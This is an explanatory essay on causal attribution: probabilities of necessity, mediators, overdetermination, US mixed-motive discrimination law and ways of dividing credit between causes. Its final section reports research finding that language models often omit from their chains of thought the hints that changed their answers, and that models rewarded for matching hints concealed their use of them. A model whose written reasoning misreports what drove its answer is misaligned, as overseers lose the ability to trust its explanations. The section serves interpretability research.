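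*Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (Chaoge, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that even a randomised experiment cannot identify the probability of necessity, and extends the limits to outcomes that come in degrees, such as how many of the five days she refuses. It also suggests assuming that a case which turns out badly under one condition tends to turn out badly under the other, which is a weaker assumption than that hunger never helps. This seems reasonable for leave, since a manager who would refuse a frivolous request when hungry is also more likely than usual to refuse it when fed. For this manager, the assumption would lower the upper limit from 1 to 0.60.

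### Looking at more of the circumstances

The employee can often learn more by dividing the record by something else he knows. Suppose half of all requests are for weeks with gaps in the rota and the rest are for fully staffed weeks. In weeks with gaps, she refuses 90% of requests when hungry and 80% when fed. In fully staffed weeks, she refuses 30% when hungry and none when fed. The averages are still 60% when hungry and 40% when fed.

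His request was for a week with gaps. For those weeks, the formula gives a probability of between 0.11 and 0.22 that hunger was necessary, so she would very probably have refused him anyway. If she was hungry when she refused a request for a fully staffed week, lunch would certainly have changed her answer. A director who knew these figures but not which kind of week a request was for could still narrow the overall range from 0.33–1 to 0.33–0.42.

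The employee's range lies entirely outside the original one because the original described an average refusal, and his was not average. *Causes of Effects* (Mueller, Li and Pearl, 2021) shows the same thing with an invented vaccine trial. Overall, between 10% and 50% of people would survive if vaccinated and die if not, but the figure was between 55% and 75% for people of one ancestry and at most 25% for people of another.

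The answer to "would she have refused anyway?" therefore depends on how much the observer knows about the case, and two observers could correctly give different probabilities. If the employee also learned that the request before his had put her in a bad mood, the probability would change again.

### Watching the steps in between

He might also hope to find out how hunger led to the refusal. If she was hungry, became irritable, lost patience with the rota and then refused, each step seems to make it more likely that hunger was responsible.

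Dawid, Humphreys and Musio (2019), in *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators*, calculated how much such observations can help. In their example, a medicine raises a child's chance of being healthy from one third to two thirds. Ann took it and is healthy, so the probability that she would not be healthy without it is between 0.5 and 1. If an observer could follow an endless chain of similar steps between the medicine and her health, and every step went as it should if the medicine were working, the range would narrow only to between 0.58 and 1. On the same assumptions, the manager's lower limit would rise from 0.33 to 0.45.

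The reason is that each step might have happened without the one before it. Dawid, Humphreys and Musio illustrate this with a row of 121 dominoes. Each has a 99.5% chance of falling if the previous one falls, and a 0.5% chance if it doesn't. Someone knocks over the first, and the last one falls. The probability that the first caused the last to fall could be as low as 0.461. Finding that the second domino fell raises this minimum only to 0.463, because it was already expected to fall. Finding that the middle one fell raises it to 0.501, which would just meet a court's standard of "more likely than not".

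Observing one well-chosen step can help more than observing an endless chain of similar ones. Suppose hunger gives the manager a headache one time in three, and she never has a headache when she has eaten. She refuses every request when her head hurts and 40% of requests when it doesn't. Her refusal rates are again 60% when hungry and 40% when she has eaten. If the employee saw her holding her head, the probability that hunger was necessary is exactly 0.60, because she would have refused him 40% of the time even without the headache. No observation of the steps in between could raise the lower limit above 0.60.

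If she had no headache, the probability that hunger caused her decision is zero, since hunger affects her decisions only through headaches. Evidence about intermediate steps can therefore rule out a suspected cause, but it rarely comes close to proving one.

Sometimes an observer knows how an intermediate step usually works but not whether it occurred in this case. *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (Dawid, Murtas and Musio, 2018) gives an example in which this knowledge narrows the range for the probability of causation from 0.60–1 to 0.60–0.76. Such knowledge lowers the upper limit but never raises the lower one.

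### What a choice reveals

Tian and Pearl show that an experiment can be much more informative when combined with a record of what people do when left to choose. They imagine a drug that relieves the symptoms of a disease. In an experiment, 16 in 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it. Mr A chose to take the drug and died. The experiment alone sets no limits on the probability that the drug was necessary to his death. The earlier formula would give a probability of at least 0.125, but it does not apply to him, because he chose the drug and patients who choose it may differ from those who don't.

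A second set of data covers 2,000 patients who made their own choice. Of the 1,000 who took the drug, two died, and of the 1,000 who did not, 28 died. According to the experiment, 14 in 1,000, or 28 people, would have died if none of the 2,000 had taken the drug. The deaths among those who did not take it already make up all 28, so none of those who took it would have died without it. The drug must therefore have killed the two users who died, including Mr A.

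Tian and Pearl admit they contrived these numbers, and with real samples the total would never match so neatly. But the method could still apply to a manager who sometimes skips lunch by choice. Comparing those days with days when the canteen was closed would show whether she tends to skip lunch on days when she would have refused people anyway.

### When two causes are each enough

The employee's request was late as well as badly timed. Suppose the manager saw both the gaps in the rota and the late notice, and either would have been enough to make her refuse. She would still have refused if either one had been the only problem, so the but-for test implies that neither caused her refusal, although nothing else did. Philosophers call such cases *overdetermination*.

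The probability of necessity has the same defect. It is zero for the gaps and for the late notice, even though she acted on both. The zero for the gaps means that finding cover would not have changed her decision, which would be useful for an employee to know. But he would be wrong to infer that the gaps had not influenced her.

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré suggested a solution, which Richard Wright later refined. In Wright's version, a factor is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. One such set consists of the gaps, the manager's knowledge of them and her concern to keep the work covered, which together were enough for a refusal, whatever the date on the form. The rest of the set would not have been enough without the gaps, so the gaps count as a cause. By similar reasoning, the late notice does too.

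The case is harder if she acted on one reason but would have acted on a second had the first been absent. Suppose she refused as soon as she saw the gaps and never looked at the date, but would have checked it and refused if the team had been full. The gaps were her only reason, but they were not a but-for cause, because she would have refused without them. The repaired test gives the right answer here only if a sufficient set must include every step leading to the outcome. A late request leads to a refusal only if she notices that it is late, and she didn't, so the late notice was not a cause.

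The repaired test can also wrongly count something as a cause. Suppose she was hungry and two people were away. When she is hungry, one absence is enough to make her refuse, but when she has eaten, it takes two. Since two people were away, it is also true that *at least one* was away. That fact and her hunger were together enough for a refusal, and neither was enough alone. The test therefore counts her hunger as a cause, even if the two absences alone made her refuse. To avoid this, the test needs a further rule about how to describe the conditions.

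Dawid and Musio limit their analysis to a single suspected cause. They think philosophers do not yet understand competing causes well enough for statisticians to go much further. They note that Joseph Halpern, who has tried to define an actual cause formally, admits his account is not fully satisfying.

### Mixed motives in court

When an employer had both a lawful and an unlawful reason for dismissing a worker, a court has to decide the case without waiting for a better theory of why people act.

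The leading US case on public employees' speech is the Supreme Court's *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977). Doyle was an untenured teacher in Ohio. He had argued with a colleague, who slapped him, and with cafeteria staff about how much spaghetti they had served him. He had also sworn about students and made an obscene gesture at two girls. Then his principal sent teachers a memo about how they should dress, and Doyle told a local radio station, which broadcast the news. About a month later the superintendent recommended not rehiring him, and the school board agreed. When Doyle asked why, the superintendent wrote back, citing his lack of tact and mentioning both the radio call and the gesture.

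The trial court held that the Constitution protected the call. Since the call had played a "substantial part" in the decision, the court ordered the board to take him back and pay his lost wages. But it also said the board had a reason, independent of the call, to let him go. The U.S. Supreme Court found this remark unclear. The board *could* have dismissed him over the other incidents, but that did not settle whether it *would* have.

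The justices unanimously sent the case back with a two-stage test. Doyle first had to show that the protected call was a motivating factor, which he had done. The board could still win by showing that it would probably have made the same decision without the call. This same-decision defence remains important in free speech cases, according to *Mount Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle*, an article from Middle Tennessee State University.

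The court first asks whether the unlawful reason was a motivating factor, then whether it was a but-for cause. If the radio call and the gesture were each enough for dismissal, the call was a motivating factor but the board wins. This test avoids giving a teacher a job he would have lost anyway. It also lets an employer act on an unlawful reason without liability if it also had a sufficient lawful reason.

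*Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989) brought a similar defence into the law on sex discrimination. Ann Hopkins had won large contracts for her accounting firm, but the firm put her candidacy for partnership on hold. Some partners complained that she was harsh with staff. Others referred to her sex when objecting to her manner, and one advised her to dress and talk more femininely. The Supreme Court held that once she had shown that her sex played a part in the decision, the firm had to prove that it would have made the same decision without considering her sex. If the firm proved this, it would escape all liability.

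Congress changed this in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. A worker now establishes discrimination by showing that race, colour, religion, sex or national origin was a motivating factor, even if the employer had other motives. An employer who proves that it would have made the same decision anyway does not have to pay damages or reinstate the worker, but a court can still declare that it broke the law and make it pay the worker's legal fees.

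The 1991 amendment did not mention age, which comes under a different statute. In *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a worker who alleges age discrimination must prove that age was a but-for cause of what the employer did. The employer never has to prove that it would have done the same thing regardless of the worker's age.

Some judges took this to mean that age had to be the only cause, as Bloomberg Law's *Legal Test for Other Job Bias Claims Clarified in LGBT Decision* (2020) reported. The U.S. Supreme Court corrected this misunderstanding in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), a case about three employers who had allegedly dismissed workers for being gay or transgender. One employer, a Georgia county, had fired Gerald Bostock soon after he joined a gay softball league. The Court told judges to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes",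 and pointed out that events often have several but-for causes. If two cars collide after one driver runs a red light and the other fails to signal a turn, both mistakes may be but-for causes of the crash. According to *The Coming Causation Revolution in Employment Discrimination Litigation*, a law review article, this is very different from what the Court had said in *Gross*.

Bostock's case also shows that the answer depends on what a court keeps the same when it imagines changing one fact. The majority changed his sex and kept his attraction to men. A woman attracted to men would have kept her job, so his sex was a but-for cause of his firing. The dissenting justices thought the court should change his sex but keep the fact that he was gay. That meant comparing him with a lesbian, whom the county might have fired too.

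An event can have several but-for causes. If a crash needed both drivers' mistakes, each mistake is a but-for cause, because the crash would not have happened without it. But when a dismissal is overdetermined, meaning that either of two reasons was enough for it, neither reason is a but-for cause, because the worker would have been dismissed anyway. A worker who has to prove that one of them was a but-for cause will therefore lose.

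The US Office of Congressional Workplace Rights (OCWR, 2020) explains that under *Babb v. Wilkie* (2020), a federal employer breaks the law if considerations of age "tainted" its decision. To get their jobs or lost pay back, workers must still prove that age was a but-for cause of the decision. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court rejected an extra requirement that some courts had imposed on workers from majority groups, but it did not change these tests of causation.

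### Who loses when nobody can tell

The table shows what each side has to prove under these rules, and the result if the evidence about what would have happened is evenly balanced.

| Type of claim | What the worker must prove | What the employer must prove | Result if the evidence is evenly balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public employee's protected speech | It was a motivating factor | It would have made the same decision | The worker wins |
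| Sex, race, colour, religion or national origin, since 1991 | It was a motivating factor | It would have made the same decision, to avoid damages and reinstatement | The worker wins in full |
| Age, private employer | It was a but-for cause | Nothing | The worker loses |
| Age, federal employer | It tainted the decision, and was a but-for cause if the worker wants the job or lost pay back | Nothing | The worker wins, but does not get the job or lost pay back |

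The employer should arguably bear the burden of proof, because it based its decision partly on an unlawful reason and has the files and the witnesses. But a superintendent who testifies that he would have dismissed Doyle even without the radio call is predicting his own behaviour in a situation he never faced, and he has an obvious interest in the answer. How the board treated other teachers would be better evidence. The call was probably necessary to Doyle's dismissal if the board had kept several teachers who swore and made obscene gestures but never called a radio station, and it probably made no difference if the board had let them all go.

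When there is no such evidence, the burden of proof decides the case. Suppose a private company refuses promotion to 60% of its older candidates and 40% of equally qualified younger ones, and age alone explains the difference. These are the manager's figures again, so the probability that age was necessary to any one refusal is between one third and 1. To win, an older candidate has to show that it is more than one half. He can't do that with these figures, so he loses. Now suppose the company refuses 60% of women and 40% of equally qualified men, and a woman has shown that her sex was a motivating factor. The company then has to show that the probability that her sex was necessary to the refusal is less than one half. It can't do that with these figures either, so she wins, although her evidence of what would have happened otherwise is no better than his.

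## Dividing the credit among joint causes

A colleague who knows about the manager's temper and her missed lunch might say that she refused mostly because of her temperament and partly because she was hungry. The colleague might mean only that a gentler manager would probably have agreed, whereas this one might have refused even after lunch. That compares two things that didn't happen, and it is not obvious that the comparison gives either cause a share of the refusal, although "mostly" and "partly" suggest that it does.

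Suppose we had ideal evidence. A large firm assigns each leave request to a randomly chosen manager and closes its canteen on randomly chosen days. The table shows how often the managers refuse requests.

| | Has eaten | Is hungry |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient manager | 10% | 20% |
| Severe manager | 30% | 80% |

Hunger and severity together raise the refusal rate by 70 points, from 10% to 80%. Hunger alone adds 10 points and severity alone adds 20. The other 40 appear only when a manager is both severe and hungry. This is an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one cause depends on the other. Hunger adds 10 points for a lenient manager but 50 for a severe one.

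### Forces, genes and bricks

In *Apportioning causal responsibility*, Sober (2010, first published 1988) asks whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. Physicists can answer this by calculating the gravitational force from the masses and the electrical force from the charges, then comparing how much acceleration each produces. Each force contributes the same amount whether or not the other is present.

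Sober contrasts this with genes and environment. A child needs both genes and food to grow at all, so we cannot say how many centimetres of a person's height came from each. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin 2006, first published in 1974) makes the same point about building a wall. If two men lay bricks, we can count how many each laid. But if one lays the bricks and the other mixes the mortar, we cannot tell who contributed more by comparing the volumes of brick and mortar.

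If the effects of hunger and severity simply added together, a severe and hungry manager would refuse 40% of requests. Severity would account for 20 points of the 30-point increase over the baseline, and "mostly temperament" would be true. The actual rate is 80%, and the additional 40 points can't be divided between severity and hunger because they occur only when both are present.

Lewontin also distinguishes the task of finding out which of two alternative causes produced something from the task of dividing the credit between causes that worked together. He thinks people once argued about "nature versus nurture" because they confused these tasks. If it took both the manager's temper and her hunger to make her refuse, asking which one caused the refusal is a similar mistake.

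### Shares of variation

Biologists cannot divide one person's height between genes and environment, so many ask how much of the *variation* in height across a population is associated with differences in each. The standard method is the analysis of variance, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean.

Suppose half the firm's managers are severe and each manager is hungry half the time. The average refusal rate is 35%. Hungry managers refuse 50% of requests on average and fed ones 20%. Each figure is 15 points from the overall average, so hunger accounts for a variance of 15², or 225. Severe managers refuse 55% and lenient ones 15%, so severity accounts for 20², or 400. The total variance of the four rates is 725, which leaves 100 for the interaction. The table shows these results as percentages and how they change with the make-up of the firm.

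| Make-up of the firm | Hunger | Severity | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half severe, hungry half the time | 31% | 55% | 14% |
| Nine in ten severe, hungry half the time | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| All severe, hungry half the time | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Half severe, hungry nine-tenths of the time | 9% | 87% | 4% |

Hunger and severity have the same effects in every row. Only the numbers of severe and hungry managers differ, yet severity's share of the variation ranges from 0% to 87%. Lewontin objected to reading these shares as shares of causation mainly because they describe one population at one time. They can also hide an interaction. In the second row, the interaction accounts for only 5% of the variation, even though hunger affects a severe manager five times as much as a lenient one.

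When every manager is equally severe, severity explains none of the variation in refusals. But while these managers refuse 80% of requests when hungry and 30% when fed, lenient managers would have refused only 20% and 10% of those requests, respectively. By the formula for the probability of necessity, severity was necessary to at least two thirds of the severe managers' refusals, and perhaps to all of them. An employee who had worked only there might blame every refusal on hunger. Similarly, Lewontin notes that genes may explain little of the variation in a trait either because they hardly affect it or because everyone has the same ones.

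Lewontin shows that severity's share of the variation is not the amount that would remain if hunger stopped varying. If the canteen in the half-severe firm closed for good and every manager was always hungry, the variance would rise from 725 to 900, because hunger widens the gap between severe and lenient managers.

Lewontin gives an example with a longer causal chain, in which genes affect skin colour and employers who discriminate by skin colour lower some people's incomes. In an analysis of variance, income would simply appear heritable, although employers could change this by no longer discriminating.

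He allows an exception when causes simply add, as forces do. Each cause then makes the same difference in every population, and the analysis can estimate it. But researchers often assume without checking that causes add. Finding little interaction in a population doesn't justify the assumption, because the population may include too few of the combinations in which an interaction would show.

### Strength compared with what?

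Northcott (2012), in *Partial Explanations in Social Science*, defines the strength of a cause as the difference it made. If *y*ₐ is the actual level of the effect and *y*꜀ is the level it would have had under some stated alternative to the cause, with everything else the same, the strength of the cause is

*y*ₐ − *y*꜀.

The effect can be a probability. For a severe and hungry manager, the strength of hunger compared with having eaten is 80 − 30, or 50 points, and the strength of severity compared with leniency is 80 − 20, or 60 points. These strengths add up to 110 points, although the two causes together raised the rate by only 70. Northcott says we should expect this when causes interact, because there is no fixed total of credit to divide. Several causes of one event can all be strong, or all weak.

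A cause that looks small can therefore be as strong as one that looks large. At the Battle of Waterloo, the British fought Napoleon to a standstill before the Prussians arrived. Northcott assumes, in line with most historians, that neither the British nor the Prussians could have won alone. If so, each army's presence made the whole difference between victory and no victory, however many soldiers it had. Likewise, a missed lunch could have made as much difference to one refusal as a lifelong temper did.

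A cause's strength doesn't depend on how fundamental it is or how early it came. Northcott imagines a chain in which an early cause raises the probability of an effect from 0.1 to 0.2 and a later one raises it from 0.2 to 0.7. The later cause is stronger because it raises the probability more. People who say that the manager's character "really" explains her refusal may be thinking of her refusals over many years, to which one lunch makes little difference.

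Sober concluded that different sciences apportion responsibility in different ways. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, replies that the same definition of causal strength covers both physics and biology once we state what each cause is being compared with. He imagines a corn plant that reaches 145 cm, grown from an expensive strain with the best fertiliser. Without genes or without an environment it would not have grown, so each has a strength of 145 cm. But the expensive strain added only 7.5 cm compared with the average result from the other strains on sale, while the best fertiliser added 45 cm compared with the other fertilisers. Biologists who say that genes and environment are inseparable are comparing each with its absence, whereas a farmer deciding what to buy is comparing the products available.

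Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, adds that we can therefore assign degrees of responsibility even for a single plant, but that none is the only correct one. Likewise, whether "mostly temperament" is true of the manager depends on whom we compare her with. Compared with a lenient manager, her severity added 60 points, more than the 50 that her hunger added. But if the director could replace her only with someone who refuses half of all requests when hungry, then compared with that person, her severity added 30 points, less than her hunger did.

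This measure is the right one for deciding what to change, but it doesn't give shares that add up to the whole. Anyone who wants such shares has to decide how to count the interaction.

### Splitting the interaction

The best-known way to divide credit among joint causes comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 proposed a method for sharing the gains of a joint venture among its members. Applied to causes, the method adds them one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each contributes.

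- If hunger comes first, it raises the refusal rate from 10% to 20%, and severity then raises it from 20% to 80%. Hunger gets 10 points and severity 60.
- If severity comes first, it raises the rate from 10% to 30%, and hunger then raises it from 30% to 80%. Severity gets 20 points and hunger 50.

On average, hunger gets 30 points and severity gets 40, which add up to the full 70. Each cause gets the effect it has alone plus half of the interaction.

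The equal split is a convention. We could instead assign the whole interaction to hunger, because the manager was severe long before she missed lunch. The shares would then be 50 for hunger and 20 for severity. Or we could divide the interaction in proportion to what each cause does alone, which would give hunger about 23 and severity about 47. All three rules use the same four refusal rates, so further observation of the managers could not show which is right.

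The argument for Shapley's method is that neither cause produces any of the interaction without the other, so there seems to be no reason to give either one more credit. This is a good argument about fairness between business partners who have to divide a sum of money. But a refusal doesn't have to be divided, and the lack of a reason to favour one cause is not evidence that each contributed exactly half.

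Even the size of the interaction depends partly on how we measure it. Suppose managers who were both severe and hungry refused 60% of requests. If we add the effects, hunger contributes 10 points and severity 20 on top of the base rate of 10%, so we would expect 40%, and the interaction is the remaining 20 points. If we multiply them, hunger doubles the rate and severity triples it, so we would expect 60%, and there is no interaction.

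### Whether causation comes in degrees

Some philosophers think the problem is the idea that one thing can be *more* of a cause than another. *Causal Contribution* (Kaiserman, 2016) argues that causation itself does not come in degrees, but that several causes can contribute to different extents to a "causing" of an effect. It analyses the extent of each contribution in terms of probability. Similarly, one of four people lifting a piano may take more of the weight, even though whether they lifted it together is not a matter of degree.

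Sartorio, in *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, challenges the assumption, common in the ethics of war, that causal contributions come in degrees. Some theorists rely on it when they argue that civilians are not liable to attack because they contribute very little to an unjust war. Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026), in *Degrees of Token Causality*, describe her main objection. Suppose two assassins fire at once. In one case, either bullet alone would have killed the victim, and in another, it takes both. If contributing more means being closer to necessary, each bullet contributes more in the case that takes both. If it means being closer to sufficient, each contributes more in the case where either would have killed. Sartorio sees no general way to choose between these standards.

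On the other side, Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, points out that much of what we say and think relies on degrees of causation, as when we ask which of two factories did more to pollute a river. Illari and colleagues cite psychology experiments by other researchers in which people were sometimes completely confident that something was a weak cause, so people's ratings of causes do not just measure how sure they are.

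These experiments show that people treat causation as a matter of degree, but not that their ratings measure how much each cause contributed. Illari and colleagues mention a game that a player wins only by both rolling a six and tossing heads. People rate the six as more of a cause of winning than the heads, although the player needed both equally. If either result would have been enough and both occurred, people rate the heads more highly. Their ratings seem to depend on how likely each result was beforehand, with the rules of the game determining whether the more or less likely result is rated higher.

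Illari and colleagues argue that degrees of causation are useful even if there is no single correct measure of them. For example, someone with diabetes may want to know how much yesterday's exercise affected the probability, timing or severity of an episode of low blood sugar, and can act on any of these. This is a good defence of measuring particular effects, but it gives little support to calling an act "mostly temperament" when the speaker has no particular measure in mind.

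### A method for two risk factors

In *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (June 2026), Luo, Deng and colleagues proposed a way to calculate two factors' shares of responsibility in a single case. They begin with the case's *causal type*, the set of outcomes it would have under each combination of the two factors. For example, a request that only a severe and hungry manager would refuse has one causal type, and a request that anyone would refuse has another.

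They then choose a rule for sharing responsibility within each type. Under their main rule, a factor gets 100% if it alone mattered, 50% if both factors mattered, and nothing if it made no difference. Since nobody can observe the type of a particular case, they average these shares over the possible types, weighting each type by its probability given what happened.

Managers who are both severe and hungry refuse 80 of every 100 requests. The table shows two ways those 80 refusals could be divided by cause, both of which fit all four refusal rates.

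| Type of request | Division A | Division B | Hunger's share | Severity's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused only if both are present | 40 | 50 | 50% | 50% |
| Refused whenever the manager is hungry, and only then | 10 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Refused whenever the manager is severe, and only then | 20 | 10 | 0% | 100% |
| Refused if either is present | 0 | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| Refused in any case | 10 | 10 | 0% | 0% |

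Hunger gets credit for 30 refusals in both divisions: half of 40 plus all of 10 in division A, and half of 50 plus half of 10 in division B. Severity gets credit for 40 in both. Out of 80 refusals, hunger's share of the responsibility for an average refusal is therefore 37.5% and severity's is 50%, while the remaining 12.5% belongs to neither. These are the same Shapley shares, expressed as percentages of all refusals.

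The calculation requires that neither factor affects the other and that nothing else affects both the factors and the outcome. The random assignments and canteen closures ensure this here, but these conditions would not hold in a firm where severe managers tend to work through lunch. The calculation also requires that neither factor ever prevents the outcome. Otherwise more types are possible and the formulas no longer apply.

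Even when these conditions hold, we cannot work out from the four rates how many requests are of each type. The proportion that only a severe and hungry manager would refuse could be anywhere from 50% to 62.5% of the 80. Each factor's overall share of the credit can be calculated exactly only because the sharing rule is balanced. A factor's shares in the two types where the factors are interchangeable (refused only if both are present, and refused if either is) add up to the same total as its shares in the two types where only one factor matters. With an unbalanced rule, Luo and colleagues can calculate only a range.

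Luo and colleagues apply the method to a worker who smoked, was exposed to asbestos and developed lung cancer. In Norwegian data, the risk was 0.12% with neither exposure, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone and 4.51% with both. Their main rule assigns about 52% of the responsibility to smoking and 46% to asbestos. A rule that gives more weight to the worker's own vulnerability assigns 33% and 30%. A rule meant to be stricter about smoking assigns it 61–62%, while one meant to be stricter about employers assigns asbestos 56–57%. Luo and colleagues note that investigators could conclude from the 61–62% that smoking is primarily responsible. But the rule that is stricter about employers would make asbestos primarily responsible, and each range is narrow only because the rule is fixed.

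The data sometimes matter more than the choice of rule. When Luo and colleagues raised the risk from asbestos alone to a hypothetical 4%, asbestos got a larger share than smoking under all four rules. A court may also decline to divide responsibility. Luo and colleagues cite a 2011 case in which the UK Supreme Court held an employer fully responsible for a claimant's mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos, although exposure at work had raised the risk by only about 18%.

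Another limitation of the method is that a type records what the manager's answers would be but not how she reaches them. Suppose either hunger or severity would have been enough to make her refuse, but she refused out of severity before her hunger had any effect. The main rule would still give hunger half the credit.

### Unknown shares and undefined shares

Suppose the manager keeps the employee waiting for half an hour because she spends ten minutes looking for a biscuit and then twenty searching the leave policy for an objection. Hunger accounts for a third of the wait and severity for two thirds, even if nobody timed her. A camera in her office would have shown this. When each cause produces a separate part of the effect, the shares are well defined even if nobody knows them.

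His request may also belong to a definite type without our knowing which. If a lenient manager would have refused it when hungry and a severe one would have agreed to it after lunch, the outcome depended on hunger and not on severity. More evidence about the request could raise or lower the probability that it is of this type.

But suppose the refusal took both severity and hunger, and the employee somehow knows that she would have agreed after lunch and that a lenient manager would have agreed even when hungry. He may still wonder whether the refusal was mostly temperament, but he already knows how her answer depended on the two causes. To give him a figure, someone would have to choose a rule for dividing the credit. On the rates in this firm, at least half of the refusals by severe and hungry managers took both causes.

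He can still decide what to do. If he wants the leave, he should ask again after lunch, and if the director wants fewer refusals on days when the canteen is closed, she could appoint a gentler manager. Either change would have been enough to get him the week off.

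## What language models' explanations reveal about the causes of their outputs

The employee can't find out how the manager would have answered after lunch, because she considered his request only once. An investigator can ask a language model the same question repeatedly, changing one thing each time. If the model also explains its answer, the investigator can compare the explanation with the changes that affected the answer.

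A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a vast amount of writing, adjusting billions of numbers inside it until it predicts the next word well. To answer a question, it calculates a likely next word from the text so far, adds that word, and repeats the calculation on the longer text.

A language model's *chain of thought* is the text it writes as reasoning before it answers. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that the third side is the square root of 25 + 144, which is 13, and then that the perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13, or 30.

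A language model's chain of thought looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, and many researchers treat it as one. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought. It classified 217 of them as having a central claim that would fail if the written reasoning did not reflect a model's real reasoning. Among the papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 had such a claim.

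### Reasoning that comes before the answer

If someone asks the model afterwards how it got 30, its explanation can't have helped to produce that answer. A chain of thought could have helped, because the model writes it before the answer. Once the model has written "13", that number is part of the text it uses to calculate everything that follows.

But the question is part of that text too, and the model may be able to get 30 from the question alone. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from the question to an answer, one through the chain of thought and one that bypasses it. If the model uses only the second route, its chain of thought is a rationalisation, even though it came before the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a 2026 study that found that models often go on writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

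Writing can also help a model when the words don't matter. Barez and colleagues cite research in which models were allowed to add meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, before answering, and then solved problems they had failed without it. The filler let them do more calculation, but nobody could learn anything from reading it.

### Changing a written step

Researchers can test whether a written step affects a model's answer by changing the step. In an example that Barez and colleagues take from a 2023 study, researchers deleted "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's reasoning about the square root of 144, and the model still answered 12. Models sometimes depart from their written reasoning without any such interference. A model might write that a triangle's third side is 16, then use the correct figure, 13, without mentioning the mistake.

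Jia and Mu (2026) did this on a large scale in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, put an error into one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step, and made the model continue from there. The table shows the results for 21,238 continuations by Gemma, a fairly small model from Google.

| Type of question | Correct answers without interference | Wrong answers after a planted error |
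|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The written steps seem to matter more when the model finds the task hard. When Jia and Mu planted false numbers in harder arithmetic problems, 64.5% of the answers were wrong. The type of error therefore doesn't seem to explain the difference between the mathematics questions, which contained false numbers, and the others, which contained false statements. Some of the wrong answers may be ordinary mistakes, since a model is more likely to make them on hard problems anyway, but the wrong continuations repeated more of the planted words than the right ones. A second model showed the same pattern. Errors spread much less in a third, which had learned from a model trained to reason at length.

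Jia and Mu conclude that if the model still gets the right answer, the written reasoning did not determine it. This is a but-for test, which can miss a cause when two causes are each enough to produce the result. The model may have been able to reach 12 either from the written step or directly from the question, in which case deleting the step would change nothing. Barez and colleagues describe evidence that when researchers block one route inside a model, another can take over. A model can also correct the planted error by writing "wait, the problem says 3, not 7". It then gets the right answer, but it has clearly used the step it corrected.

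### The hint test

In the standard test, an investigator asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, the investigator checks whether its chain of thought mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. In one version, they showed models worked examples in which the correct answer always had the same letter. According to Barez and colleagues, the models often chose that letter for the next question too, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' reasoning never mentioned the pattern and instead supported whichever answer they had chosen, much as shoppers in the stocking study praised the stockings on the right.

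Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* used six kinds of hint to test whether models trained to write long chains of thought acknowledge hints that change their answers. When a hint changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded models for answers that matched a hint. The models learned to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

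Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download and run. He asked each model 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. A hint counted as an influence only if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases on average, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models did not reliably acknowledge hints more often.

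Unlike the employee, Young can compare two answers to the same question. He also turned off the randomness in how models normally choose words, so few of the switches are likely to be accidents. For most of these answers, he can be fairly sure that the hint was a but-for cause.

It is harder to decide whether a model has acknowledged the hint. Young used two methods. In one, another language model judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. The other searched for telling words, such as "professor", and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models.

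| Hint | Acknowledged, according to the judge | Acknowledged, according to the word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

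The word search and the judge differ most in the professor case. A model can write that a professor favours B and then argue for B on other grounds. The word search counts this as an acknowledgement, but the judge may not. A manager can likewise mention that she hasn't eaten without saying that this is why she is refusing.

The results for DeepSeek-R1 depend heavily on the method. It acknowledged hints 39% of the time in Anthropic's study, 59% in another study from 2025 and 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge was more lenient and that the model may have changed. We therefore can't learn much about a model from a single percentage unless we also know which hints and judge were used. These studies show at most that models often leave out a hint that changed their answer, and that they acknowledge some hints more often than others. In a study of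 logic puzzles that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

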